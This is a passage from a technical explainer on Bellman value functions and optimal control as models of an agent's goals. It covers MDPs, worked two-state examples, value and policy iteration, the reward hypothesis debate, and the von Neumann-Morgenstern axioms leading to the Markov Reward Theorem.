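# Bellman value functions and optimal control as a model of an agent's goals

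## Reward, policy and the recursive definition of value

Optimal control is the mathematics of choosing actions over time to make some total, such as profit earned or fuel burned, as large or as small as possible. Engineers use it to steer rockets and run chemical plants, and economists use it to model saving and investment. Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology and neuroscience use it to describe how an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, pursues a goal. They represent the goal by a numerical reward that the agent collects at each step, and a good way of behaving is one that collects a lot of reward over the long run.

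Most of the mathematics depends on a second quantity, value. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, given how it will behave. This definition is recursive, because the value of a situation equals the expected reward of the next step plus the expected value of the situation that follows. The equation that expresses this is named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman, who built a general theory around such equations in the 1950s.

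Researchers start from the same few definitions but disagree about what the mathematics implies for goals. Some treat the reward as the goal itself, while others treat it as a numerical record of the agent's preferences. A third group derives imprecise, probabilistic choice from a trade-off between gaining reward and limiting how much information the agent processes, and one school in neuroscience replaces reward with the agent's prior beliefs about what will happen to it. Researchers also dispute whether every goal fits the recursive form, how much an observer can infer about rewards from behaviour, and whether value causes behaviour or only describes it.

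### States, actions and rewards

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from reward). At each step t, the agent observes a state sₜ and picks an action aₜ. One step later it receives a reward rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and enters a new state sₜ₊₁. Two tables specify the whole problem. One gives the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The other gives the expected rewards r(s, a).

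One example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It has two states, a high and a low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but may drain the battery. If the battery dies, the robot receives a reward of −3 and somebody has to rescue it, after which the battery is full again.

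The Markov condition requires that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. *Markov Decision Problems*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, compares this with classical mechanics, where a body's position and momentum, together with the forces on it, are enough to predict its motion, however it got there. Sutton and Barto add that the condition is best understood as a restriction on the state, not on the process. If the chance of the robot's battery dying depended on the hours since its last charge as well as on the label "low", the two labels would not be adequate states, and the designer would have to include the hours.

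Sutton and Barto attach the reward to a step, so it may depend on the action taken. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) attach it to the state alone. They point out that this loses no generality, because one can always define larger states that include the previous state and action, and a reward for the step then becomes a reward for the new state. In either version, the reward for a step depends only on that step. The reward also comes from outside the agent as Sutton and Barto define it. They draw the agent's boundary at the limit of what it can change at will, which is usually narrower than its body. An animal's muscles are therefore part of its environment, and so is whatever computes its rewards, even if this happens inside its skull.

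### Policies and returns

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1 in each state. A policy differs from an everyday plan, which is a list of things to do. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) first called any sequence of decisions a policy, but then argued that the complete sequence is unnecessary because a rule that determines the next decision from the current state is enough.

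Choosing among rules leaves far fewer options than choosing among sequences. Twenty steps with two options each allow more than a million sequences, whereas a problem with a two-way choice in just one state has only two deterministic rules of this kind. A rule can also respond to chance events, which a fixed sequence cannot. The older sense of "policy" as a list of actions is still used in active inference, a theory of behaviour from neuroscience. Da Costa and colleagues call such a list an action sequence to prevent confusion and keep "policy" for the rule.

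What the agent tries to make large is the return, some total of the rewards along its path. For a task that ends, like a game or a trip through a maze, a plain sum will do. If the task has no end, the plain sum can be infinite, and then it no longer separates good behaviour from bad: an agent that earns 1 at every step forever and an agent that earns 2 both have an infinite total. The common remedy is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to its delay:

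Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ below 1 and rewards no larger than some maximum R, the return never exceeds R/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a reward loses half its weight in between six and seven steps. The expected discounted return at this γ equals the expected undiscounted sum of rewards in a process that has a one-in-ten chance of ending after every step. Da Costa and colleagues present discounting as a way to keep infinite sums finite, and they set γ to 1 when the number of steps is limited. The choice of γ can also change which of two policies has the higher return, as the example below shows.

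### The Bellman equation for a fixed policy

The state value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π from then on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s, whatever π recommends there, and follows π afterwards. Both definitions involve an average over infinitely many possible futures, so neither looks easy to compute. The way out is to separate the first reward from the rest. In the sum for Gₜ, every term after the first contains a factor γ. Taking that factor out leaves the return as it stands one step later:

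Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ (rₜ₊₂ + γ rₜ₊₃ + …) = rₜ₊₁ + γ Gₜ₊₁

Putting this into the definition of value gives

V(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s ]

V(s) = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ Gₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s ]

V(s) = E[ rₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s ] + γ E[ Gₜ₊₁ | sₜ = s ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance and the policy may bring. The last line uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

Now take the two terms in turn. The expected first reward is the average of r(s, a) over the actions that the policy might choose, Σₐ π(a | s) r(s, a). For the second term, average over the actions and then over the states to which they may lead. Suppose the agent has landed in s′. By the Markov condition, the earlier state and action carry no further information about what follows, and the policy too depends on nothing but s′. The expected return from there is therefore V(s′), by the very definition of value. Collecting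 the pieces yields the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is Q(s, a), so V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

V appears on both sides of the equation, which must hold at every state at once. A problem with n states therefore gives n linear equations for n unknown values, and when γ is below 1 they have exactly one solution. If there were two solutions, let D be the largest gap between them at any state. Subtracting one version of the equation from the other cancels the rewards, so the gap at each state is γ times an average of the gaps at its successors, which is at most γD. D is therefore at most γD, so it must be zero and the two solutions are the same. *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (Flemming, 2024) contains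 the proofs that the textbook leaves out.

The derivation holds for any policy, good or bad. Once the policy is fixed, no decisions remain, and the MDP reduces to a random process that generates rewards. Howard (1960), an early book on the subject, covers Markov processes with rewards before it introduces decisions. The Bellman optimality equation goes a step further by replacing the average over the policy's actions with the value of the best action.

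### A two-state example

Suppose an agent has two states, A and B. In A it has two actions: "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps it in A, and "go" gives a reward of 0 and takes it to B. In B it has one action, which gives a reward of 3 and leads to A or B with equal probability. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

Suppose first that the agent always stays when it is in A. The two Bellman equations are

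V(A) = 1 + 0.9 V(A)

V(B) = 3 + 0.9 [ ½ V(A) + ½ V(B) ]

The first gives 0.1 V(A) = 1, so V(A) = 10. With that, the second becomes 0.55 V(B) = 7.5, so V(B) = 13.64.

If the agent always goes instead, only the equation for A changes:

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 V(B)

V(B) = 3 + 0.9 [ ½ V(A) + ½ V(B) ]

Substituting the first equation into the second gives V(B) = 3 + 0.405 V(B) + 0.45 V(B), or 0.145 V(B) = 3, so V(B) = 20.69 and V(A) = 18.62. The table shows that the values for an agent that tosses a fair coin each time it is in A fall in between. The last two columns give the action values in A, which assume that the agent chooses freely once and then follows the policy.

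| Policy in A | V(A) | V(B) | Q(A, stay) | Q(A, go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 10.00 | 13.64 | 10.00 | 12.27 |
| Toss a coin | 16.25 | 18.75 | 15.63 | 16.88 |
| Always go | 18.62 | 20.69 | 17.76 | 18.62 |

One can also approximate these values without solving the equations. The method starts with a value of zero everywhere, puts the current estimates into the right-hand side of the equations, takes the results as the new estimates, and repeats. For the policy of always going, the successive estimates for A and B are 0 and 3, then 2.7 and 4.35, then about 3.92 and 6.17. These are the expected discounted rewards over one, two and three steps. By the argument used above for uniqueness, the largest error shrinks by at least 10% per round, and after a hundred rounds both estimates are within 0.001 of the true values.

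State B gives a reward of 3 on every visit, under every policy, and the agent has no choice to make there. But its value is 13.64 if the agent will stay in A once it gets there, and 20.69 if the agent will leave A at the first opportunity. The difference comes entirely from what the agent will do later in A. A reward is assigned to a state or a step, but the value of a state also depends on the policy, the transition probabilities and γ. B's reward therefore can't be recovered from its value alone, though someone who also knew these and the values of the possible next states could solve the Bellman equation for it. Subtracting 0.9 times the average value of the next state from V(B) gives 13.64 − 10.64 = 3 when the agent stays in A and 20.69 − 17.69 = 3 when it leaves.

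Reward and value can also rank actions in opposite orders. In A, staying has the higher reward, yet going has the higher action value in every row of the table. This ranking depends on the discount factor γ. For an agent that starts in A, always going beats always staying only when γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0.2, staying is worth 1.25 and going about 0.68. The rewards are the same whatever γ is, so they do not determine what the agent should do until the discount factor is also specified.

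Sutton and Barto call it natural to reward a chess player with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any unfinished position. All unfinished positions therefore have the same reward, but they can differ in value. Value also depends on who is playing. A winning endgame may be worth nearly 1 to a grandmaster and not much to a beginner who will probably spoil it, although both receive the same reward for the same result.

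### Softmax choice

Real agents seldom follow a deterministic rule. A common way to model their inconsistency is the softmax policy, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). The parameter β, called the inverse temperature after a formula of the same form in statistical physics, sets how strongly choice depends on differences in value. All actions are equally likely at β = 0, and the probability of choosing the highest-valued action approaches 1 as β grows without limit. In the bottom row of the table, the value of going exceeds that of staying by 0.86, so a softmax agent using these values would go with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5. Adding the same constant to both values would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. However, the bottom row assumes that the agent will always go in future, whereas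 an agent that chooses by softmax on every visit to A will sometimes stay. Its values must account for this future noise, as the middle row does for β = 0.

### Origins in dynamic programming

The idea of computing values from later ones is older than Bellman's equation and comes from backward induction, a method for problems with a last step. One first works out what to do at the final decision in every situation that might arise, then uses the results to settle the decision before it, and so on back to the start. The earliest proof by backward induction that Schwalbe and Walker (1997) could find is in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory. Da Costa and colleagues, like many textbooks, appear to be wrong in crediting the method to the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. For *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*,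 Schwalbe and Walker translated the German original and found no backward induction in it. Zermelo asked how quickly a player in a winning position can force the win. He argued that a win need never take more moves than the game has positions, since a player who met the same position twice could have played the later move the first time.

Bellman began working on multi-stage decision processes in the summer of 1949 as a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that worked for the US Air Force. In the autobiographical excerpts that Dreyfus collected in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he says he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the autumn of 1950 to hide his mathematical work from Charles Wilson, a Secretary of Defense who could not bear the word "research". The dates do not quite fit, because Wilson took office in January 1953 and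 Bellman had published a paper with "dynamic programming" in its title in 1952. In the preface to *Dynamic Programming* (1957), Bellman gives a different reason, that "multi-stage decision processes" was a formidable set of terms.

Bellman mainly wanted to find the best policy, so most of his equations contain a maximum over decisions. The recursion for a fixed policy appears in his 1954 paper as a first approximation. He considers an investor who divides a sum of money x between two uses at every stage. Each use yields a return and leaves a fraction of the money for the next stage. Bellman starts with the policy of always putting everything into the second use, which yields h(x) and leaves bx. The total return f₀ of this policy satisfies f₀(x) = h(x) + f₀(bx), which is the return now plus the return from what remains. Choosing the best first split and then following the original policy gives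 a total at least as high, and Bellman repeats this step to approach the optimum.

The 1954 equations represent chance as a probability distribution over the next state. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) studies the version with finitely many states and a table of transition probabilities. Bellman had in mind a factory machine that can fail in several ways, and a manager who must decide after each item whether to inspect it, repair it or let it run. The equations add up expected payoffs over N stages without discounting, so the totals grow without limit as N increases. Bellman proved that, under certain conditions on the probabilities, they grow in the long run at a steady rate per stage, which is the same whatever state the machine starts in.

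## Goals as reward functions in optimal control

In Bellman's factory, only the table of payoffs describes what the manager wants. The transition probabilities describe how the machine breaks down and what a repair achieves, and anyone with both tables can compute everything else. The simplest view of goals in optimal control is that every agent's goal is its reward function, and that the agent computes value in order to reach that goal. Strictly, the goal also includes the rule for adding up rewards, because the same rewards can call for different behaviour when the discount factor γ is 0.2 than when it is 0.9.

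### The case for treating reward as the goal

A reward function can stay the same when only the agent's circumstances change, as a goal should. In the two-state example, the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in A and 3 on every visit to B. Suppose an obstacle now blocks the way to B four times out of five, and when the way is blocked, "go" leaves the agent in A with no reward. Always staying is still worth 10 in A, but always going falls from 18.62 to 7.40, so the agent should now stay. Its value function and best policy have changed, but it still wants the same rewards, one of which has become harder to get.

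Separating reward from value also helps designers. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also earned reward for capturing pieces might capture them even when doing so loses the game. Captures often help, but how much depends on the position, and the program can learn this as part of its value function. Further play can correct errors in the value function, but if the reward is wrong, it only makes the program better at pursuing the wrong goal.

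A single number per step can also express a goal with several parts. For a robot arm that moves objects, a designer can give 1 for each object placed and subtract a little for jerky motion, so that the arm learns to be both productive and smooth. In a maze, a reward of −1 for every step before the exit makes the return equal to minus the number of steps, so the agent does better by leaving sooner. A reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, without discounting, gives the same return to an agent that leaves after ten steps and to one that wanders for ten thousand. If reward is the goal, then the goal here is only to get out eventually, and the wandering agent achieves it even if the designer wanted a quick exit.

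### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

Richard Sutton turned this approach into a general claim, the reward hypothesis, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces to 2004. The hypothesis holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as an attempt to maximise the expected sum of a "received scalar signal", the reward. Because a scalar is a single number, competing aims have to share one scale. Because the rewards add up, the agent cares about the total along its path and gives no special weight to the worst moment. Because the agent maximises the expected total, a guaranteed total of 5 is as good as an even chance of 0 or 10.

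Researchers disagree about whether every goal meets these conditions. Bowling and colleagues set out axioms under which a goal does. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and Skalse and Abate's *The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects the claim that every goal meets the conditions.

In 2021, Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the different claim that reward is enough for intelligence. They proposed that intelligence, with abilities such as perception, language and imitation, serves "the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment". For example, a squirrel that maximises its survival time has to find food, remember where it is and deal with rivals, so one reward would account for all these abilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) quotes and disputes the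 claim.

The reward hypothesis concerns what goals are and does not address how capable an agent is of reaching them. One could accept that every goal has a reward function and still doubt that maximising any of these functions would produce language. Conversely, maximising one well-chosen reward in a rich environment might produce every ability, even if some goals had no reward function. Bowling and colleagues do link the hypothesis to ability, using the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If this definition is right and the reward hypothesis is true, solving the problem of maximising expected reward would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

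Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward could give rise to knowledge, learning, imitation and some use of language. They object that most intelligent agents have several objectives, and that maximising a weighted sum of these objectives rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose one policy earns 10 units of food and no safety, a second earns 10 units of safety and no food, and a third earns 4 units of each. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two policies scores 5 or more, while the third scores 4. An animal that needs some food and some safety on every occasion would still choose the third.

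This example counts against weighted sums more than against scalar reward. A designer could reward the agent at the end with the smaller of the two totals, as long as the state keeps track of both. The argument about adaptability is harder to answer. An agent that has only received the combined number cannot tell how much of it came from food, so if safety starts to matter more, it has to learn again from the start, whereas an agent that recorded the two objectives separately can adjust almost at once. But this is a reason to give a learner more information than its reward, and an agent with that information could still have a scalar reward as its goal.

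### The principle of optimality

If an agent's goal is a reward function, the next step is to find the policy that best serves it. Comparing all policies is impractical even in small problems, since fifty states with two actions each allow more than 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. Bellman avoided this comparison with what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the initial state and first decision, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that results.

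If the fastest route from Paris to Rome passes through Milan, for example, its last part must be a fastest route from Milan to Rome. Otherwise the traveller could replace that part with a faster one and arrive earlier. The replacement works because the time from Milan to Rome does not depend on how the traveller reached Milan. The same reasoning applies in an MDP because, under the Markov condition and the additive return, a better continuation raises the total without changing the rewards already collected.

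The principle of optimality fails if it is read to mean that an optimal policy must continue optimally from every state the agent can reach. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which the agent acts foolishly in a state that it can reach, but only with probability zero. The mistake does not lower the expected return from the start, so the policy is optimal from the start even though its continuation from that state is not. The paper recommends reasoning from the optimality equation instead of the principle. Da Costa and colleagues' definition also rules out such cases, because it counts a policy as optimal only if no other policy has a higher value in any state at any time.

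To derive the equation, let V\*(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves in s, and let Q\*(s, a) be the highest expected return after taking action a in s. The action brings an expected reward r(s, a) and leads to some state s′. The most the agent can expect from there is V\*(s′), so

Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′)

The agent is free to choose the first action, and the highest value in s is therefore the largest of these numbers:

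V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V\*(s′) ]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, so ordinary elimination can no longer solve them for all states at once.

### Backward induction, value iteration and policy iteration

When the number of steps is fixed, backward induction gives the exact solution. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this backward reasoning with a trip to the grocery store. To be at the store I need to drive there, and to drive there I should first put my shoes on.

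Suppose the agent in the two-state example, still with γ = 0.9, is in A with one step left. It should stay for a reward of 1, because going earns nothing before the end. With two steps left, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and going is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent should go. Each row of the table can be calculated from just the two values in the row above it, except for the last row, which applies when the process never ends.

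| Steps left | Stay in A | Go from A | V\*(A) | V\*(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 2.70 | 2.70 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 4.32 | 4.32 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 4.89 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 7.81 |
| No end | 17.76 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.69 |

The best action in A depends on the number of steps left, so a policy for a process with an end must account for both the time and the state. Da Costa and colleagues prove that backward induction always produces an optimal policy, and that every optimal policy satisfies the conditions of backward induction.

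A process without an end has no last step to start from, but value iteration can still perform the same calculation by applying the earlier method of repeated estimates to the optimality equation. The estimates can start at any values. If they start at zero, the rows of the table show the successive rounds, and the estimates approach the values in the bottom row. The two actions are already ranked correctly in the second round, when the estimate for A is 2.70, far below its final value of 18.62.

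Policy iteration, a method associated with Howard, starts from a policy instead. It computes that policy's values exactly by solving the linear Bellman equations, then switches to the action with the highest action value in each state, and repeats both steps until no switch improves the policy. If an agent always stays in A, staying has an action value of 10 and going has 12.27, so the agent switches to going. Under the new policy, staying has an action value of 17.76 and going has 18.62. Going is still better, so the procedure stops after evaluating two policies.

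Switching to the new policy never lowers the value of any state. The method selects new actions so that, in every state, taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout. The same holds in the next state the agent reaches, so taking new actions for two steps is at least as good as for one. Repeating this argument for more steps gives the new policy in the limit. Each round before the last improves the policy, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure must end. When it does, the current values satisfy the optimality equation.

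Bellman thought the value function mattered less than the policies that achieve it, and suggested that it may be wiser to approximate the policies directly. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) describes direct policy searches, which adjust the mapping from states to actions without using values. They are useful when values are hard to learn but a good policy is easy to find. An agent can therefore pursue reward without computing value. Since value is itself defined in terms of reward, this is a further reason to locate the goal in the reward.

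### Why there is only one optimal value function

Discounting makes each round of value iteration a contraction, an operation that brings any two sets of estimates closer together. If two sets of estimates differ by at most D in any state, the updated values they give for any one action differ by at most γD, by the argument given earlier for a fixed policy. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen this gap, because if every number in one list is within γD of its counterpart in another, the largest numbers in the two lists are also within γD of each other.

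With γ below 1, the optimality equation therefore has at most one solution, like the equation for a fixed policy. The contraction also guarantees that a solution exists. If the first round of value iteration changes the estimates by at most C, the second changes them by at most γC, the third by at most γ²C, and so on. The changes sum to at most C/(1 − γ), so the estimates converge to a limit that another update leaves unchanged.

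This limit is the value function of any policy that takes an action that attains the maximum in each state. For such a policy, the optimality equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation, whose only solution is the policy's value function. No other policy can do better, because value iteration can start from any policy's values and reach the same limit without ever lowering them. The values never fall because a maximum is at least as large as an average.

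The argument shows that the optimal values are unique, but several policies may achieve them. At γ = 0.4, staying and going are both worth 1.67 in A, so an agent that always stays, one that always goes and one that tosses a coin are all optimal. All three have a value of 4.17 in B. The reward function and γ therefore do not always determine what an optimal agent will do.

If γ is 1 and the process never ends, the solution is not unique, because adding the same constant to the value of every state gives another solution. Bellman expected the physical background of a problem to supply uniqueness in such cases. In his investment problem, each use of the money leaves only a fraction for the next stage, which has much the same effect as a discount factor.

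### Acting for distant reward

An agent that has the optimal values can act well by looking one step ahead. If it goes from A, it gives up an immediate reward of 1 but reaches B, which has a value of 20.69, instead of staying in A, which has a value of 18.62. The gain of 2.07 comes one step later, so it is discounted to 1.86, which exceeds the lost reward by 0.86. This is the difference between the optimal action values in A, 18.62 for "go" and 17.76 for "stay", so the agent goes. Looking one step ahead is enough because the values of A and B already take every later visit to B into account. An agent that has stored the action values can pick the larger one without knowing the transition probabilities.

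In some problems, immediate gains and losses are enough to find the best action without a value function. In one of Bellman's examples, a miner has two gold mines and a single delicate machine. Each attempt in a mine either yields a fixed fraction of the gold there or wrecks the machine for good, with known probabilities. The miner does best by always choosing the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman reports a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro showing that this rule does not always hold in more complicated problems.

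### Hidden states and continuous time

Agents often do not know which state they are in. The can-collecting robot, for instance, may have an unreliable battery gauge. Such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Friston and colleagues explain how to turn it into an ordinary MDP by treating the agent's beliefs as states. A belief b assigns a probability b(s) to each state s. After an action, the agent uses the transition probabilities to predict how likely each next state is. It then multiplies each of these probabilities by the chance of the new observation in that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new belief depends only on the old belief, the action and the observation, so beliefs satisfy the Markov condition. The reward for an action is the average of r(s, a) under the belief, and the optimality equation holds with b in place of s.

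The agent may then value information for what it makes possible. Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize worth 10 and the other a penalty of 10. The agent can open a box, which ends the task, or first accept a reward of −1 to learn where the prize is. If it gives probability p to the likelier box, opening that box has an expected reward of 20p − 10. Finding out first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, because the prize then comes one step later and is discounted by a factor of 0.9. The agent should therefore find out first unless p is above 0.9. It gets no reward for knowledge itself, but it will give up some reward to learn where the prize is. This extension makes the values harder to compute, because even two hidden states allow infinitely many beliefs and the agent can no longer list all the values in a table.

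Rockets and chemical plants raise another difficulty, because they change continuously and need steering at every moment. Bellman obtained the equation for this case by letting the time between decisions shrink to zero. Let V(x, T) be the largest total reward, without discounting, that the agent can collect from state x in the remaining time T. If action a earns reward at the rate r(x, a) and changes the state at the rate f(x, a), then

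∂V/∂T = maxₐ [ r(x, a) + f(x, a) ∂V/∂x ]

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, whose first two names come from a related equation in classical mechanics. The left-hand side is the value of a little more time. On the right, the agent weighs an action's immediate reward against its effect on future reward, as in A. The derivative ∂V/∂x is the gain in future reward per unit of change in the state. Random disturbances add a second-derivative term. Bellman assumed that V is smooth, but it can have kinks, and mathematicians have since developed more general solutions for those cases.

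### Where rewards come from and why agents should maximise them

All these methods take the reward function as given. In engineering, it usually comes from a designer. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this case from one where the agent has its own preferences and can compute the reward from what it observes. When a designer supplies the reward, the agent's goal can differ from the designer's, as in the maze with a reward of 1 at the exit.

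Animals have no designer to specify a reward function, and evolution is an awkward substitute. Vamplew and colleagues point out that natural selection favours reproduction, while animals seek food, water, sex and company, and need not represent reproduction as a goal. Even salt intake involves taste receptors, digestive signals and detectors of blood concentration. A biologist who wants a single reward function has to decide how to combine these signals, and the Bellman equation does not determine how. Friston and colleagues call the approach circular and remark that it would be difficult to specify a reward that explains why someone is reading their paper.

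The view also doesn't explain why an agent should maximise exactly. An optimal agent in A goes every time because going is better by 0.86, and it would do the same if the difference were 0.001. The equations ignore the computation needed to make such a choice, which can be enormous. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its optimality equation exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers. They treat the optimal policy as an ideal that real agents can only approximate. Subtracting a penalty for computation from the reward would give the agent a larger optimisation problem, which also takes computation to solve. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions both the reward hypothesis and the habit of treating learning as a search for a solution. It proposes a broader study of agents in which those that maximise a reward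 signal are an important special case.

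## Reward as a representation of preferences

On a second view of goals in optimal control, an agent's goal is its preference ranking of the ways things might go, and a reward function is one way to write that ranking down. Reward functions cannot represent every ranking, so the reward hypothesis becomes a mathematical question about which preferences they can represent.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares reward to the syntax of a language and preference to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Doubling every reward in the two-state example would double all the values but not change the ranking of policies, so both sets of rewards express the same preferences.

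Bowling and colleagues define preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Because chance affects what happens, the agent must also rank gambles, meaning probability distributions over histories. This ranking does not depend on the environment. The environment only limits which gambles the agent can bring about. The agent prefers one policy to another if, for every history length from some point onwards, it prefers the gamble that the first policy produces.

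### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions under which an agent's preferences amount to maximising the expected value of a number assigned to each outcome. Suppose a hiker can climb to a summit, walk to a lake or stay at home. Completeness requires her to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she prefers the summit to the lake and the lake to home, she also prefers the summit to home, which rules out cycles.

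Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are combined with the same chance of a third. Suppose a storm may keep the hiker at home, and is equally likely whichever trip she plans. If she prefers the summit to the lake, she must still prefer planning for the summit, however likely the storm is, as long as it is not certain. Continuity requires that there be some chance of reaching the summit, with home as the alternative, that she finds exactly as good as the lake for certain.

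Suppose an agent is indifferent between the lake and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the summit and a 0.3 chance of home. If we give home a utility of 0 and the summit a utility of 1, the lake has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of the summit or home has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent should prefer the lake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the four axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence exactly when some utility function u ranks every gamble by its expected utility. The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales.

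When the outcomes are histories, this theorem assigns a utility to each history but doesn't divide it into rewards for single steps. Suppose someone chooses fish or pasta at lunch and again at dinner, and wants variety. A day has a utility of 1 if the two dishes differ and 0 if they are the same. These preferences satisfy the four axioms because they rank gambles by expected utility. One can always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far, and Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis is then trivially true. But if lunch alone has a utility of 0, the reward for pasta at dinner is 1 after fish and 0 after pasta. This reward is not Markov, because it depends on an earlier step. In longer histories, the reward may depend on everything that has happened, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

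### Temporal γ-indifference and the Markov Reward Theorem

To obtain a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about how an early step affects preferences over what follows. They first show that preferences over gambles can express how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. If the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so it prefers A to B as strongly as it prefers C to D. Gambles with unequal chances can express other ratios between the strengths of two preferences.

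In their notation, t is a single transition (an observation and an action), and t·A is that transition followed by the gamble A. The axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, requires that for each transition t there is a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two gambles:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

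Writing out the expected utilities and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ]

Putting transition t first therefore multiplies every difference in utility by γ(t). If the hiker must take a train with γ(t) = 0.9 before either outing, the gap between the summit and the lake falls from 0.3 to 0.27. If γ(t) = 1, the gap stays the same, and an agent with an even chance of each of two histories is indifferent to which one the transition delays.

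The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each transition such that, for every history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where u ranks gambles by expected utility and the empty history has a utility of 0. To derive this from the axioms, let A be the history h and let B be the empty history. The previous equation becomes u(t·h) − u(t) = γ(t) u(h), and r(t) is simply another name for u(t), the utility of the transition on its own. Conversely, if the recursion holds, r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A), which leaves the fifth axiom. The other four follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

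Applying the recursion repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃), a discounted sum of rewards. In an MDP, where a transition is a state and an action, averaging over chance and the policy gives the expected utility of the next n steps:

Vₙ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ(s, a) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) Vₙ₋₁(s′) ]

If γ is the same everywhere and below 1, this becomes the usual Bellman equation as n grows. Here the adding and discounting of rewards follow from conditions on preferences, whereas the usual derivation assumes them. The value of a policy is the expected utility of the histories it produces.

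The preferences also determine the discount. If a transition has a utility of 10 and repeating it immediately raises the total to 19, the second occurrence adds 9, so γ(t) is 9/10, or 0.9. Bowling and colleagues use this calculation, which works only for transitions whose own utility is not zero, in an algorithm that constructs rewards and discounts from an agent's preferences. A transition with γ(t) = 0 ends an episode, because nothing after it affects the utility. If γ(t) = 1 for every transition, the agent cares about the undiscounted sum of rewards. The preferences determine the rewards except for the choice of unit.

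### Earlier results on variable discounting

Pitis (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed discount cannot capture every rational preference. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path has a utility of 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100, and Pitis also assigns utilities to routes that include jumps. These preferences seem rational, but if a three-state MDP with a fixed discount gives the best routes their correct values, it ranks staying on the high path below staying on the middle one.

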